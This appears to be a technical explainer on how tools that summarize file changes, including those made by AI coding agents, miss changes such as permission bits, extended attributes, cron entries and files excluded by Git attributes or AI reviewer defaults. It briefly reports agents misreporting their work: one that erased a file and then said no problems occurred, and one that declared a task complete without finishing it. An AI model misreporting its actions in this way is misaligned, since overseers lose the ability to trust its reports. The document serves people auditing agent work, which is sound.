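# Blind spots of tools that turn raw system change records into semantic descriptions

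## How a raw change record becomes a description, and where changes drop out

A change description is a readable account of what a person or program changed on a computer, such as a commit message, a pull-request summary or the checkpoint list in a coding tool. It is based on a change record, the raw evidence of what changed. The record may be a log of file edits, a comparison of two versions of a project, a copy of the altered parts of a filesystem, or a trace of the requests that running programs made to the operating system. A summarizer is the program that turns the record into a description. Some summarizers follow fixed rules and others use a language model.

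These accounts matter more now that people hand programming work to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by editing files and running commands. One request can lead to hundreds of operations, and the person who made it often reads a short paragraph at the end instead of the record. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command does to the filesystem. In 68% of the reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately afterward wrote that no problems had occurred. Most of the reports come from GitHub issues, where people post when something has broken, so the 68% is not an estimate of how often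 agents misdescribe ordinary work.

Most omissions need no misbehaving agent. They follow from what the recording tool stores and from what the summarizer does with it.

### One upgrade, eight changes

Suppose someone asks an agent to upgrade the logging library of a small web service from version 3.4 to 3.8. The agent adapts the calls in `src/logger.js`. It runs the package manager, which rewrites the project's lockfile, `package-lock.json` (a machine-written file that fixes the exact version, source and checksum of every dependency). It makes `scripts/rotate-logs.sh` executable, so that the system can run it as a program. It replaces `test/fixtures/sample.log.gz`, a compressed log that the tests read. It also switches the symlink `config/current.json` from the 3.4 settings to the 3.8 settings (a symlink is a filesystem entry that holds the path of another file and redirects most accesses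 to it).

The agent also adds a Git hook, a script that Git runs at set moments, to check the logging calls before each commit. It adds a line to the crontab, the table of timed jobs on Unix-like systems, to run `rotate-logs.sh` every night. Last, it sets an extended attribute on the 3.8 settings file to mark the version of the settings format. An extended attribute is a small named value that the filesystem keeps beside a file's contents.

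All eight changes are harmless, and a careful colleague would mention most of them. Only three alter the contents of an existing project file. The other five are in permission bits, symlink targets, Git's own directory, the job schedule and extended attributes. Each of these is a different state channel, meaning a kind of place where a system can store a change.

The most readily available change record is a Git diff. Git is a version-control program that stores a project's history as commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the project's files with a pointer to the previous snapshot. The working tree is the set of files on disk that people and agents edit. The index is a staging area between the working tree and the history, where Git collects the content of the next commit. Git records the contents of tracked files in commits. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines tracked files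 as those in the last snapshot plus any newly staged ones, and all other files as untracked.

A diff, unlike a log, compares two states. According to Git's glossary, Git stores states rather than changes. It computes a diff on request from two endpoints, so a file that an agent created and deleted between them does not appear in the diff.

A diff can be empty even when files have changed, depending on which two states it compares. According to Git's manual, plain `git diff` compares the working tree with the index, `git diff --cached` compares the index with the last commit (`HEAD`), and `git diff HEAD` compares the working tree with that commit. If the agent stages all its work with `git add`, plain `git diff` prints nothing. If it then commits, `git diff HEAD` also prints nothing, and a summarizer has to compare against the commit from before the task. None of the three commands shows a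 new file that hasn't been staged.

With nothing yet committed and Git on its default settings, `git diff HEAD` gives this for the upgrade:

| Change | What the diff contains |
|---|---|
| Calls adapted in `src/logger.js` | The removed and added lines, with a few unchanged lines around them |
| `package-lock.json` rewritten | The removed and added lines, often hundreds of them |
| `rotate-logs.sh` made executable | Two header lines, `old mode 100644` and `new mode 100755`, and no text |
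| `sample.log.gz` replaced | Two shortened hashes and a line stating that the binary files differ |
| `config/current.json` repointed | The old target path as a removed line, the new one as an added line |
| Git hook added | Nothing |
| Crontab entry added | Nothing |
| Extended attribute set | Nothing |

Git prints a file's mode as six octal digits that combine its type with its permission bits, so 100644 means an ordinary file and 100755 means an executable one. A reader who does not know this can read the third change without recognizing it.

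The three empty rows have different causes. The hook is in `.git`, where Git keeps its own data, and Git does not track that directory. The crontab is outside the repository. The extended attribute belongs to a tracked file, but a Git snapshot has no field for it.

### Five stages and four outcomes

A change passes through up to five stages on its way into a description.

1. Capture: a tool writes the change record. Its capture scope is the set of state channels and locations that the record covers at all. The crontab entry is outside the capture scope of a Git diff.
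2. Selection: a program keeps part of the record and sets the rest aside, by path, by file type or by a list of exclusions. A rule that skips lockfiles would remove `package-lock.json` here.
3. Rendering: a program turns each remaining change into text or a visual diff. The new fixture, a file of many thousand bytes, comes out as a single line.
4. Fitting: a program cuts the rendered text to a size limit, such as the amount of text that a language model accepts at once.
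5. Wording: the summarizer writes the account from whatever is left.

Real tools merge or skip stages, and the same rule can apply at different stages. For example, a project's ignore list causes a loss at capture if the recording tool applies it, because the ignored files never enter the record. If the summarizer applies the list while reading a complete record, the loss happens at selection, and anyone who opens the record can still find the files. *AgentStepper* (2026), a debugger for coding agents, has few stages. It turns each modification by one of the agent's tools into a commit and attaches a message that summarizes the change. The developer can click through to the exact diff, so a poor message doesn't hide the change.

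Each change has one of four outcomes. Suppose the upgrade is described as "Upgraded the logging library to 3.8 and adapted the calls in `src/logger.js`, refreshed dependencies, updated a test fixture (5 files changed)." The description of the source edit is specific enough that a reader knows which file to open and why. The lockfile and the fixture are described generically, so the reader learns that something changed but not what. "Refreshed dependencies" would fit a lockfile with one new version number as well as one with forty new packages.

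The description includes the executable script and the symlink in its count of five files but doesn't otherwise mention them. Tools often give only a count. *Checkpointing*, a manual page for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, shows a sample checkpoint list with entries such as "add tests (modified 1)", and the user has to run another command to see the change. A count still has some use, since a reader who can match only three of the five files to the words knows that the description leaves out two.

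The sentence leaves out the hook, the crontab entry and the extended attribute, and nothing in it, including the number five, suggests that anything is missing.

A later stage normally cannot restore what an earlier one lost. The exception is a summarizer built on a language model that can also read the agent's conversation. If the agent wrote there that it had scheduled a nightly job, the description may mention the job even if the record of it was lost. That part of the description is then based on the agent's claim, which can be wrong, as with the agent that erased a file and reported no problems.

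### Four kinds of record

Agents' own edit logs capture the narrowest range of changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps one so that users can undo its work. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session. It tracks only edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on the agent, lists these as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. Checkpoints do not include changes made through shell commands such as `sed -i`, which edits a file directly.

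Claude Code's checkpoints also usually leave out edits by subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent hands parts of a task. The exception is a type of subagent called a "forked skill", when it runs in the foreground during the user's own turn. Edits that a person makes by hand and edits from concurrent sessions are usually left out too, unless they touch the same files as the current session. Restoring a checkpoint also skips symlinks and hard links.

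Anthropic states these limits and describes checkpoints as a way to recover quickly within a session, for use alongside version control. The limits become a blind spot when someone treats the checkpoint list as a complete record of changes. If only shell commands have changed files since a given checkpoint, the menu has no option to restore code, just as when no files have changed.

A snapshot of the whole project directory closes part of this gap. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that uses both an operation log and snapshots. The log covers only the agent's own tools. In Bui's example, it misses `npm install` modifying `package-lock.json`, which is the lockfile change in the upgrade above. OpenDev therefore also keeps a shadow Git repository, separate from the user's own, and stores a snapshot of the project there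 at every step that modifies files. Kiro also uses a shadow repository, which should capture changes made by shell commands, although its manual does not state this explicitly. According to the manual, Kiro tracks only files in the working directory that were modified during the session, and diffs of binary files "may not be useful".

Bui's claim that Git's storage gives "perfect file-level restoration" is too generous. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system for agents built on the same kind of snapshot and lists what the snapshots omit: everything inside `.git` directories, empty directories, every permission bit except the executable one, and all effects outside the workspace. The system also deliberately excludes caches, build directories and files containing secrets. OpenDev copies the user's ignore rules into its shadow repository, so its snapshots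 also omit whatever the project ignores. For the upgrade, a shadow repository holds the same five changes as the ordinary diff. Its advantages are that it captures new files that nobody has staged and keeps a separate state after each step.

One could instead infer the changes from the shell commands themselves. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) does this to rebuild the state of a repository after each of an agent's edits. Its deliberately narrow parser scans the command text for known patterns, such as a `cat` command that writes a block of text into a file. Exact string matching also fails on some edits that the real tool had accepted. Any parser that reads only the command text has difficulty with commands such as `npm install`, which do not name the files they will write.

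A container layer has a much wider scope. A container is an isolated environment with its own filesystem. Docker, a container program, commonly builds that filesystem as an overlay, with read-only layers from a prepared image at the bottom and one writable layer on top that receives every change. The top layer therefore records changes anywhere in the container's own filesystem, inside the repository or outside it. The command `docker diff` prints these changes as a list of paths, marking each file or directory A for added, D for deleted or C for changed. The hook and the crontab entry both appear in this list, but the executable script, the repointed symlink and the rewritten source file each appear only as a C and a path. The layer holds the new contents and permission bits, so these details are lost in rendering, and a better program could read them from the same layer.

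Docker counts changes from when the container was created. If the agent cloned the repository into a running container, every file in it is marked A, so the list doesn't show which files the agent later edited. Background activity also fills the list. Docker's sample output for a container running the web server nginx has 19 lines, all of them device entries, log files and temporary directories. The largest omission is changes inside mounted directories, which `docker diff` does not list because a volume, or a folder mounted from the host machine, is not part of the writable layer. People often mount the repository this way when they run an agent in a container. In that case, `docker diff` would list only the crontab entry out of the eight changes.

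System-call traces capture the most activity. To write a file, change a permission or open a network connection, a program has to make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A trace lists these calls in order with their arguments, so it can include a file that existed for only one second between two snapshots. However, a tracer that follows the agent's processes records the edit to the crontab but not the nightly run, because the system's own scheduler starts that. A trace can also miss individual changes to a file that a program has mapped into memory, since the program can alter it there without a write call for each change. The main drawback is volume. Installing a package can take thousands of calls, none of which is equivalent to the statement "the lockfile now names version 3.8", so a tool has to do far more selection and wording than it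 does with a diff.

*ShellVis* (2026) runs shell scripts in a sandbox while the user edits them. It records more detail than a snapshot but less than a full trace, listing the files that each command added, removed or modified. Scripts can also affect the network, other processes and devices, but the paper leaves sandboxing these to future work.

The next table compares the three other records on the same eight changes. Its entries depend on three assumptions: the agent edited the source file and the hook with its editing tool and used shell commands for everything else, the repository was already in the container's image, and the trace follows every process the agent started.

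| Change | Edit log | `docker diff` | System-call trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source edit | Old and new text | C and path | Calls that write the file |
| Lockfile rewritten | Nothing | C and path | Calls that write the file |
| Script made executable | Nothing | C and path | A call with the new mode |
| Fixture replaced | Nothing | C and path | Calls that write raw bytes |
| Symlink repointed | Nothing | C and path | Calls with the new target |
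| Git hook added | Path and text | A and path | Calls that write the file |
| Crontab entry added | Nothing | A or C, and the path of the job table | Calls that write the job table |
| Extended attribute set | Nothing | C and path, as a rule | A call with name and value |

A record that captures more changes can still miss some that a narrower record includes. The edit log misses six of the eight changes but includes the full text of the hook, which is absent from the Git diff. It is hard to say how much a repository diff misses in practice. Of the incidents and demonstrated exploits that Zhong and colleagues examined, 15% involved harm to system files and 14% involved harm to the user's own files outside the project. Their remedy is a filesystem that stages an agent's changes until the user commits them.

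### Gaps in the record and gaps in the description

The sample description of the upgrade omits both the symlink and the crontab entry. The Git diff contains the symlink's old and new targets, but the summarizer left them out. Changing the selection rules, raising the size limit, rewriting the instructions to the language model, or rerunning the summarizer on the same diff might recover them. The diff contains nothing about the crontab, so describing that entry requires a different record.

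The distinction also limits what an automatic check can find. A program can list every change in the record and remove those the description covers, which leaves the description's remainder. For the upgrade, the remainder would be the script and the symlink. It would not include the hook, the crontab entry or the extended attribute, because the program starts from the Git diff, which doesn't contain them. An empty remainder is therefore good evidence that the summarizer covered every recorded change, but it doesn't show whether other changes fell outside the capture scope.

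Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, ran an experiment that isolates the effect of what the record contains, though they were studying how to resume an agent's unfinished work, not how to describe it. They built a repair task whose success depended on a database file outside the repository, froze the machine partway through, and let new agents continue from three starting points with the same remaining budget. Agents that started from scratch solved the task in none of five attempts. Agents that started from the saved Git diff also solved it in none of five, because the diff did not contain the database. Agents that started from a snapshot of the whole machine solved it in four of five.

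The numbers are small, the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and one of the two researchers works for Daytona, which makes the snapshot system. The researchers also designed the task so that the database would matter. The result therefore shows that such a gap can be decisive, but not how often it is. On another task, where most of the progress was in project files, agents that continued from a Git diff or from replayed commands succeeded on all four attempts.

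The only failure from a full snapshot resembles a gap in the description. The agent read the one remaining migration (a script that updates a database's structure), started the server and declared the task complete without applying the migration. The restored machine had the database and everything else the agent needed, so a larger snapshot would not have helped.

The obvious way to fix a gap in the record is to widen the capture scope or add a second record. Because no record covers everything, a system can also act at the boundary of what it captures. *Cordon* (2026) describes a runtime that holds an agent's local changes in a provisional copy until it approves them. When a tool would alter state through a channel the runtime cannot undo, the runtime either blocks the operation or records that the agent has crossed the boundary. If the agent had edited the crontab under such a rule, the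 summarizer would have had at least one line showing that an operation took place whose effects the record does not cover.

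## Permission bits, ownership and extended attributes

Two of the eight changes in the logging upgrade affect only metadata, the information that a filesystem keeps about a file in addition to its contents. The agent made `rotate-logs.sh` executable and put an extended attribute on the new settings file. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, metadata determines who may read or change a file and which rights a program has while it runs.

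### What a file's metadata contains

Each file has an inode, a record of its type, mode, owner, group, size and timestamps. According to *INODE(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, the mode has 12 bits in addition to the file type. Nine of them are permission bits, which grant reading, writing and execution separately to the file's owner, its group and everyone else. In octal notation, each of the three gets one digit, the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for execution. Mode 0644 lets the owner read and write a file, and lets the group and everyone else only read it. Mode 0755 also lets all of them execute it.

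The other three bits share the leading digit. Setuid (4000) makes a program run with the rights of the file's owner instead of the user who starts it. Setgid (2000) does the same with the file's group, and on a directory it makes new files inherit the directory's group. The sticky bit (1000) on a directory stops ordinary users from deleting or renaming one another's files there. The GNU manual (manpagez copy) gives `/tmp` as the common case.

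The effect of setuid depends on who owns the file. A program with mode 4755 gives whoever runs it root's rights if it belongs to root, the administrator account, but only an ordinary user's rights if it belongs to that user.

An access control list (ACL) adds permissions for named users and groups besides the file's owner and group. For example, the entry `user:deploy:rw-` lets the account `deploy` read and write a file that belongs to someone else. On a file with such entries, the middle digit of the mode gives the upper limit on permissions for the group and all the named entries, not the group's own permissions.

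Linux sorts extended attributes by the prefix of their names. Applications may use names that start with `user.` as they like, and the version mark in the upgrade is one of these. Names that start with `security.` belong to the kernel's security functions, and one of them can grant privilege. Linux divides root's power into units called capabilities. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, an administrator can attach capabilities to a program file, and the system stores them in the attribute `security.capability`. When someone starts the program, the kernel computes which capabilities the process may use:

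```
P'(permitted) = (P(inheritable) & F(inheritable))
              | (F(permitted) & P(bounding))
              | P'(ambient)
```

P denotes the process's sets before the start, P' its sets afterward, and F the file's sets. The operator `&` gives the intersection of two sets, and `|` gives their union.

Suppose an ordinary user with no capabilities starts a program whose file has `CAP_NET_RAW` in its permitted set. According to the Linux man-pages, this capability allows the use of raw network sockets, which give direct access to network packets. The first line of the formula yields nothing because the user's process has no capabilities to inherit. The last line also yields nothing because the kernel clears the ambient set when a file has capabilities. The middle line yields `CAP_NET_RAW` because the bounding set, which limits what a file can grant, normally contains every capability. If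 the file's effective bit is on, the program can use the capability at once. The file's mode can still be an ordinary 0755.

File capabilities also change what setuid does. A setuid-root program normally receives every capability in the bounding set. If its file has capabilities attached and an ordinary user starts it, it receives only those. If the attached set is empty, it runs under root's user ID but has no capabilities.

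### The one permission that Git keeps

Git preserves very little permission, ownership or extended attribute data. Its data model documentation lists three fields for each entry in a stored directory: a name, a file type and the ID of the contents. There are five file types, including 100644, 100755 and, for symlinks, 120000. There is no field for the owner, group, ACL or extended attributes. The numbers look like Unix modes but are only labels, so Git's maintainer, Hamano (2025), proposed wording for the documentation that avoided the word "mode".

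The rule dates from April 2005. Torvalds (2005), in *Be much more liberal about the file mode bits*, reduced the permissions to a single test: if the owner may execute the file, Git records 0755, and otherwise it records 0644. He left everything else to the umask, a user setting that limits the permissions of new files. Applied to some common changes, the test gives these results:

| Change on disk | Git's mode before and after | In the diff |
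|---|---|---|
| 0644 to 0744: the owner may now execute | 100644, 100755 | Two header lines |
| 0600 to 0644: everyone may now read | 100644, 100644 | Nothing |
| 0644 to 0666: everyone may now write | 100644, 100644 | Nothing |
| 0755 to 4755: setuid added | 100755, 100755 | Nothing |

A user reported the behavior in the first row as a bug because the diff gave 100755 for a file whose real mode was 0744. Liu (2019), in *[Bug] git diff assumes executable permissions change is always 0755*, replied that this was expected, since Git tracks only the owner's executable bit and extends it to the group and others. A summarizer that turns `new mode 100755` into "everyone can now run this script" may be wrong, because the diff shows only that the owner can run it.

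Git keeps the numeric IDs of a file's owner and group in its index, but only to check quickly whether the file might have changed. After a change of owner, Git examines the file again, finds the same contents and executable bit, and prints no difference.

Git can miss changes even to the executable bit, depending on the `core.fileMode` setting. According to Git's configuration manual, some filesystems lose the bit, so `git clone` and `git init` test the filesystem and choose the setting to match. Git compares the bit on disk with the recorded one if the setting is `true`, the default, and ignores any difference if it is `false`. In a Baeldung tutorial's example of the `false` setting, `ls -l` lists a script as executable for its owner, while Git's index still has 100644 and `git diff` prints nothing.

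Git's `core.fileMode` setting affects only comparisons with the files on disk. Mode changes between two commits still appear in the diff, as do changes staged explicitly with `git update-index --chmod=+x`. Git stores the setting in its configuration, outside the diff, so a summarizer needs to read it separately before reporting that no executable bit changed.

### Mode-only changes in diffs, statistics and APIs

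In a textual diff, each file has header lines followed by hunks, which are blocks that start with `@@` and contain the added and removed lines. The diff for `rotate-logs.sh` has the two mode lines in the header and no hunks, so a program that passes only hunks to a language model drops the file. It also loses the mode change when a file's contents changed too, and for a new script it passes on the text but not the header line `new file mode 100755`.

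Shorter formats vary in what they retain. The list of changed files marks the script M, a letter that in Git's definition covers a modification of the contents or the mode, so the line looks the same as one for an edit. The expected output in Git's *diff.diff-tree_--stat_initial_mode*, part of the program's test suite, shows what the usual statistics contain for a file whose mode alone changed:

```
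file0 | 0
1 file changed, 0 insertions(+), 0 deletions(-)
```

When only a file's mode has changed, `git diff --stat` prints a zero beside its name, which a reader could take for an error. Adding `--compact-summary` puts `(mode +x)after the file name, and `--summary` prints `mode change 100644 => 100755 file0`. The raw format is the most useful for a program. When Git compares two commits, this format shows both modes and two identical content IDs, which proves that the contents stayed the same. For files on disk that differ from the index, it shows zeros in place of the new ID, so the output can't prove this.

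These outputs used to be worse. According to the change history of Git's *t4006-diff-mode.sh*, a bug in May 2005 removed mode-only changes from the output. Until October 2012, `git diff --stat` reported "0 files changed" when the only change was making a file executable. Torvalds, who fixed this, wrote that the old behavior was not sane and pointed out that the command printed nothing when there were no changes at all.

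A code host's API can also omit the file mode. For each file in a pull request, GitHub's REST API returns a path, a status, line counts, a content hash and sometimes a `patch` text, but no mode field. The `patch` text starts at the first hunk, so it leaves out the header lines where Git records mode changes. A mode-only change therefore appears as a file with zero additions, zero deletions and no patch, as does a replaced binary file. GitLab's merge request API includes the old and new modes as `a_mode` and `b_mode`. On GitHub, a summarizer can get the modes by requesting the complete diff as text or looking them up in the stored directory trees.

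### Tools that record the other fields

Backup and integrity tools have to preserve or check metadata, so their records cover more of it. The file-copying program rsync can compare a project with a copy from before the task and list the differences without copying anything. With the options for ACLs (`-A`) and extended attributes (`-X`), it might print this line:

```
.f...po...x tools/packet-monitor
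```

Each of the 11 characters has a fixed meaning:

| Position | Character | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `.` | No transfer of the file's contents |
| 2 | `f` | An ordinary file |
| 3 | `.` | No checksum difference |
| 4 | `.` | Same size |
| 5 | `.` | Same modification time |
| 6 | `p` | Different permissions |
| 7 | `o` | Different owner |
| 8 | `.` | Same group |
| 9 | `.` | No difference in access or creation time |
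| 10 | `.` | Same ACL |
| 11 | `x` | Different extended attributes |

Unless the user asks for checksums, rsync compares files by size and modification time, so the dot in position 3 does not prove that the contents are equal. The common archive option, `-a`, includes permissions, owner and group but not ACLs or extended attributes. Even with extended attributes enabled, a run by an ordinary user covers only `user.` attributes, which excludes file capabilities. The line also omits the old and new values. The `p` could mean that the file gained setuid or that it lost a permission nobody used, so a summarizer that receives only this output can describe the change only in general terms.

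AIDE, a program that detects unexpected changes on a system, stores attribute values in a database and can print the old and new values side by side. Its configuration selects attributes by group: `p` for permissions, `u` and `g` for owner and group, `acl` for access control lists, `xattrs` for extended attributes and `caps` for file capabilities. Some groups work only if the installed version supports them. The older tool mtree compares a directory with a written specification and uses keywords such as `mode`, `uid` and `gid`.

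Tools that search for recently modified files can miss changes to ownership and permissions. According to the Linux Programmer's Manual, changing a file's owner, group or mode updates its status-change timestamp (ctime) but not its modification time, so the search has to check ctime as well.

### Are metadata changes mostly noise?

Many developers would rather not see mode changes. *Windows Git users* (Zhang, 2010), a message to Chromium browser developers, reported that more and more source files had become executable because people were accidentally committing the executable bit through a version of Git for Windows. Scivision's *Git file mode permissions* describes false mode changes on files shared between Windows and Linux, and on clusters where several users work with the same files. Both recommend setting `core.fileMode` to `false`, but the Git for Windows wiki page *File names, Branch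 names, Path quotation, Executable bit and file modes, core.FileMode* warns against changing the setting unless its value is wrong.

The complaint is fair for C++ source files. Nobody runs them directly, so their executable bit has no practical effect, and a description can group forty such changes in one line. But turning the setting off goes too far, because it also hides when a shell script becomes executable, which does matter.

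Git never records setuid bits or file capabilities, so they cannot add noise to its diffs. Few programs on a typical system have either, and a single change can determine whether everyone who runs a program gets root privileges. An ordinary account cannot add a file capability, because writing the attribute requires the `CAP_SETFCAP` capability. An agent that runs as root, or that installs packages with root privileges, can add one during normal work.

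Raising an alarm for every change to these attributes would mislead readers. Several Linux distributions have changed `ping`, the network test program, from a setuid program to one with `CAP_NET_RAW`. A tool that reported only the new capability would make this look like an increase in privilege, although `ping` lost all of root's other powers. The tool should report both changes in one statement.

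### Recording values and stating effects

A system-call trace includes the new mode but usually not the old one, so it cannot show on its own whether a file gained or lost a permission. The record therefore has to contain values from before and after the task. On Linux, a recorder can save the output of `stat`, `getfacl`, `getfattr` and `getcap` for the relevant files at the start and compare it with the output at the end.

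A recorder running inside a container may not see all of a file's capability attribute. Since Linux 4.14, a file capability set inside a container with its own user IDs can include the ID of that container's root account, and it takes effect only in that container. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel omits this ID when a program inside the container reads the attribute. The system can also ignore setuid and file capabilities entirely, for example on a filesystem mounted with `nosuid`.

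With the values at hand, a summarizer can describe the change by what it allows:

| Recorded change | Generic description | Description by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0644 to 0755 on `rotate-logs.sh` | "Permissions updated" | Every user can now run the script as a program |
| Mode 0755 to 4755, owner root | "Permissions updated" | The program now runs with root's rights, whoever starts it |
| ACL entry `user:deploy:rw-` added | "Access settings changed" | The account `deploy` can now read and change this file |
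| `CAP_NET_RAW` added, effective bit on | "Attributes changed" | The program can now use raw network sockets, whoever starts it |

The first row needs the mode from the disk because a Git diff alone would support only the statement about the owner. If the summarizer has no information about an attribute's purpose, as with the version mark on the settings file, it can report only the attribute's name and its old and new values without guessing.

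## Git attributes and exclusion lists that keep files out of view

A project can tell Git, its code host or an AI reviewer not to show the contents of certain files. In the logging upgrade, one line in a settings file would replace several hundred changed lines of `package-lock.json` with a statement that two binary files differ. Such a rule applies only when a tool selects or renders changes, so the full change remains in the repository and a tool with different settings can recover it.

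### The attributes file

A `.gitattributes` file is a text file that assigns attributes to paths. These attributes are instructions to Git and related tools, and have no connection with a filesystem's extended attributes. Each line consists of a pattern and one or more attributes:

```
package-lock.json   -diff linguist-generated
*.jpg               diff=jpg
manual.pdf          binary
```

According to Git's manual, a bare name such as `diff` sets an attribute, a leading dash unsets it, and an equals sign gives it a value. If no line mentions an attribute for a path, the attribute is unspecified there.

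Patterns in an attributes file work almost like those in an ignore file, which lists paths that Git should leave untracked, except that a pattern matching a directory does not apply to the files in it. The line `dist/ -diff` therefore has no effect, whereas `dist/** -diff` suppresses the text of everything in the directory. A summarizer that parses the file by ignore-file rules would wrongly conclude that the first line hides those files. Running `git check-attr` is safer because it prints the values that Git uses.

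### What each setting does to a diff

The `diff` attribute determines whether Git prints changed lines for a file. If it is unspecified, Git inspects the contents and prints the changed lines if the file looks like text and is not too large. If it is set, Git always prints them, even if the file contains bytes that don't normally occur in text. If it is unset, Git prints only that the binary files differ, whatever the file contains.

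Git's manual suggests unsetting the `diff` attribute for PostScript documents, many of which contain only ordinary characters but produce long, meaningless diffs. Git then labels the files "binary" instead of showing the changed lines. The same setting works on source code, so a summarizer that reports "binary file updated" may be describing a change to a JavaScript program. If the user has asked for binary patches, the diff contains the whole change, but in an encoded form that a person can't read.

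The `binary` attribute is a macro that expands to `-diff -merge -text`, which turns off text diffs, line-by-line merging and line-ending conversion. A diff looks the same with `binary` as with `-diff` alone.

A Git attribute such as `diff=jpg` selects a diff driver, a named group of settings in Git's configuration. A driver can name an external command, which Git runs instead of its own comparison. The reader sees whatever the command prints, which doesn't have to resemble a diff. The command can also ignore differences that its programmer considered insignificant.

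A driver can instead use the `textconv` option to name a program that converts the file to text. Git runs the program on the old and new versions of the file and compares the two texts line by line. The manual's example uses `exif`, which prints the data that a camera stores with a photograph, such as the date. If someone replaces the picture but keeps this data, the two texts are identical and the comparison shows no changes. The manual warns that the conversion loses the image itself.

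Text conversion also makes Git's output depend on the command. `git diff`, `git log` and `git show` apply it, but `git format-patch`, which prepares commits for sending by email, never does. For the same change to a photograph, a summarizer that uses `git diff` can therefore receive lines of camera data, while one that uses `git format-patch` receives a binary patch.

GitHub uses the attribute `linguist-generated` to recognize generated files, which a program writes from another source. According to GitHub's documentation, the site leaves marked files out of the repository's language statistics and hides their diffs by default. The pull request still lists these files, and a reader can open their diffs. The attribute has no effect on Git's own diffs.

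GitHub can collapse a file's diff even if nobody has marked the file as generated. According to GitHub's documentation, Linguist, the program that classifies files on the site, has a built-in list of common generated paths. GitHub hides the diffs of generated files by default, but not those of files marked as documentation or third-party code. Other hosts may treat the `linguist-generated` attribute differently. In the request *Minimize diffs of files matching `linguist-generated` in .gitattributes*, a user reports that GitLab 15.8.1 still showed such files in full.

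| Setting | What the reader sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `diff` | Added and removed lines | Nothing |
| `-diff` or `binary` | The path and a line stating that binary files differ | All changed lines |
| `diff=name`, external command | Whatever the command prints | Whatever it ignores |
| `diff=name`, text conversion | Changed lines of the converted text | Whatever the conversion drops |
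| `linguist-generated` on GitHub | The path, with the diff collapsed | Nothing, once the reader opens the diff |

Some attributes change a file's contents before Git compares them. A `filter` attribute can name a "clean" command, which converts the file before Git stores it. The diff shows the converted version, so an edit that the command removes appears on disk but not in the diff. The `text` attribute can hide changes to line endings in the same way.

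An attribute can also make a file readable. Git treats UTF-16 text as binary, and PowerShell scripts sometimes use UTF-16. If the project declares the encoding with the `working-tree-encoding` attribute, Git stores the script as UTF-8 and can print its changed lines.

### Which rule wins

Several files can assign attributes to the same path. Git gives them this order of precedence, from highest to lowest:

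1. `.git/info/attributes`, a file inside Git's own directory
2. `.gitattributes` in the same directory as the path
3. `.gitattributes` in each parent directory, up to the top of the project, with nearer directories first
4. The user's global attributes file, by default `~/.config/git/attributes`
5. The system-wide attributes file

Within one attributes file, a later line overrides an earlier one. Git resolves each attribute separately, so a higher-precedence file can change `diff` and leave `linguist-generated` as a lower-precedence file set it.

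Suppose the logging service's `.gitattributes` contains `package-lock.json diff` because the team wants to see changes to its lockfile. One developer finds the output tiresome and adds `package-lock.json -diff` to `.git/info/attributes`, which is not part of any commit. On that developer's machine, `git diff` then prints one line for the upgraded lockfile, while a colleague who compares the same two commits sees every changed line.

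A summarizer that runs in the developer's copy has the same restricted view, but a code host does not, because pushing commits does not upload `.git/info/attributes`. A tracked `.gitattributes` file can name a diff driver, but each machine's local configuration defines the command that the driver runs.

### The default lists of AI reviewers

AI reviewers read a pull request, comment on it and often write a summary. Most of them remove some files from their input first. CodeRabbit, one such service, calls its summary a walkthrough. CodeRabbit's *Path-based review instructions* lists the default exclusions in 14 groups, which include:

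- lockfiles, among them `package-lock.json`, `yarn.lock` and everything ending in `.lock`
- checksum files ending in `.sum`, such as Go's `go.sum`
- compiled code, including `.so`, `.exe` and `.wasm` files
- archives, including every `.gz` and `.zip` file
- serialized Python objects ending in `.pkl` or `.pickle`
- `.tfstate` files, in which the infrastructure tool Terraform records what it manages
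- directories named `generated`, `gen`, `dist` or `node_modules`

Excluded files do not appear in the walkthrough. GitHub can still show them in the pull request's file list, so only the description loses them. For the logging upgrade, CodeRabbit's defaults would drop the lockfile and the compressed test log, two of the five changes in the Git diff. The walkthrough could include even the generic lines "refreshed dependencies" and "updated a test fixture" only if CodeRabbit inferred them from the remaining files.

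These rules match files by path without checking their contents, so they can exclude hand-written code. A directory named `gen` may contain such code, and CodeRabbit's list also includes `.glsl` and `.hlsl` files, which are graphics processor programs that people often write by hand. A project can restore any path by adding it to the filters without the exclamation mark that signals exclusion.

Copilot code review, GitHub's own AI reviewer, also skips files by type. GitHub's documentation lists dependency management files such as `package.json` and `Gemfile.lock`, log files and SVG images. The longer list is on a separate page, *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review*. A copy of that page on another server adds `.gitignore`, `requirements.txt`, `tsconfig.json`, and directories named `vendor`, `generated`, `dist` or `bin`. It also lists `build.gradle` and `next.config.js`, which contain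 code that runs when someone builds the project and can therefore affect the result as directly as a source file.

The same list makes an exception for Rust files in `bin` directories, where Rust programmers commonly keep source code. Hand-written scripts in other languages get no review if they are in `bin`.

The two reviewers overlap less than their descriptions suggest. GitHub presents its list as a set of examples, so a file that is not on it may still be excluded:

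| Path | CodeRabbit's defaults | Copilot's published list |
|---|---|---|
| `package-lock.json` | Excluded | Excluded |
| `package.json` | Not listed | Excluded |
| `sample.log.gz` | Excluded | Not listed |
| `.gitignore` | Not listed | Excluded |
| `vendor/` | Not listed | Excluded |
| `terraform.tfstate` | Excluded | Not listed |

A third service, CodeAnt AI, has the opposite default. According to its *Review Configuration*, it reviews every file in a pull request except those the project excludes, but it does not analyze files listed in `.gitignore`. Git keeps tracking a committed file after someone adds it to `.gitignore`, so the file can appear in a diff without CodeAnt AI analyzing it.

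### Can the author of a change decide what reviewers see?

The location of these rules gives rise to an argument with three premises:

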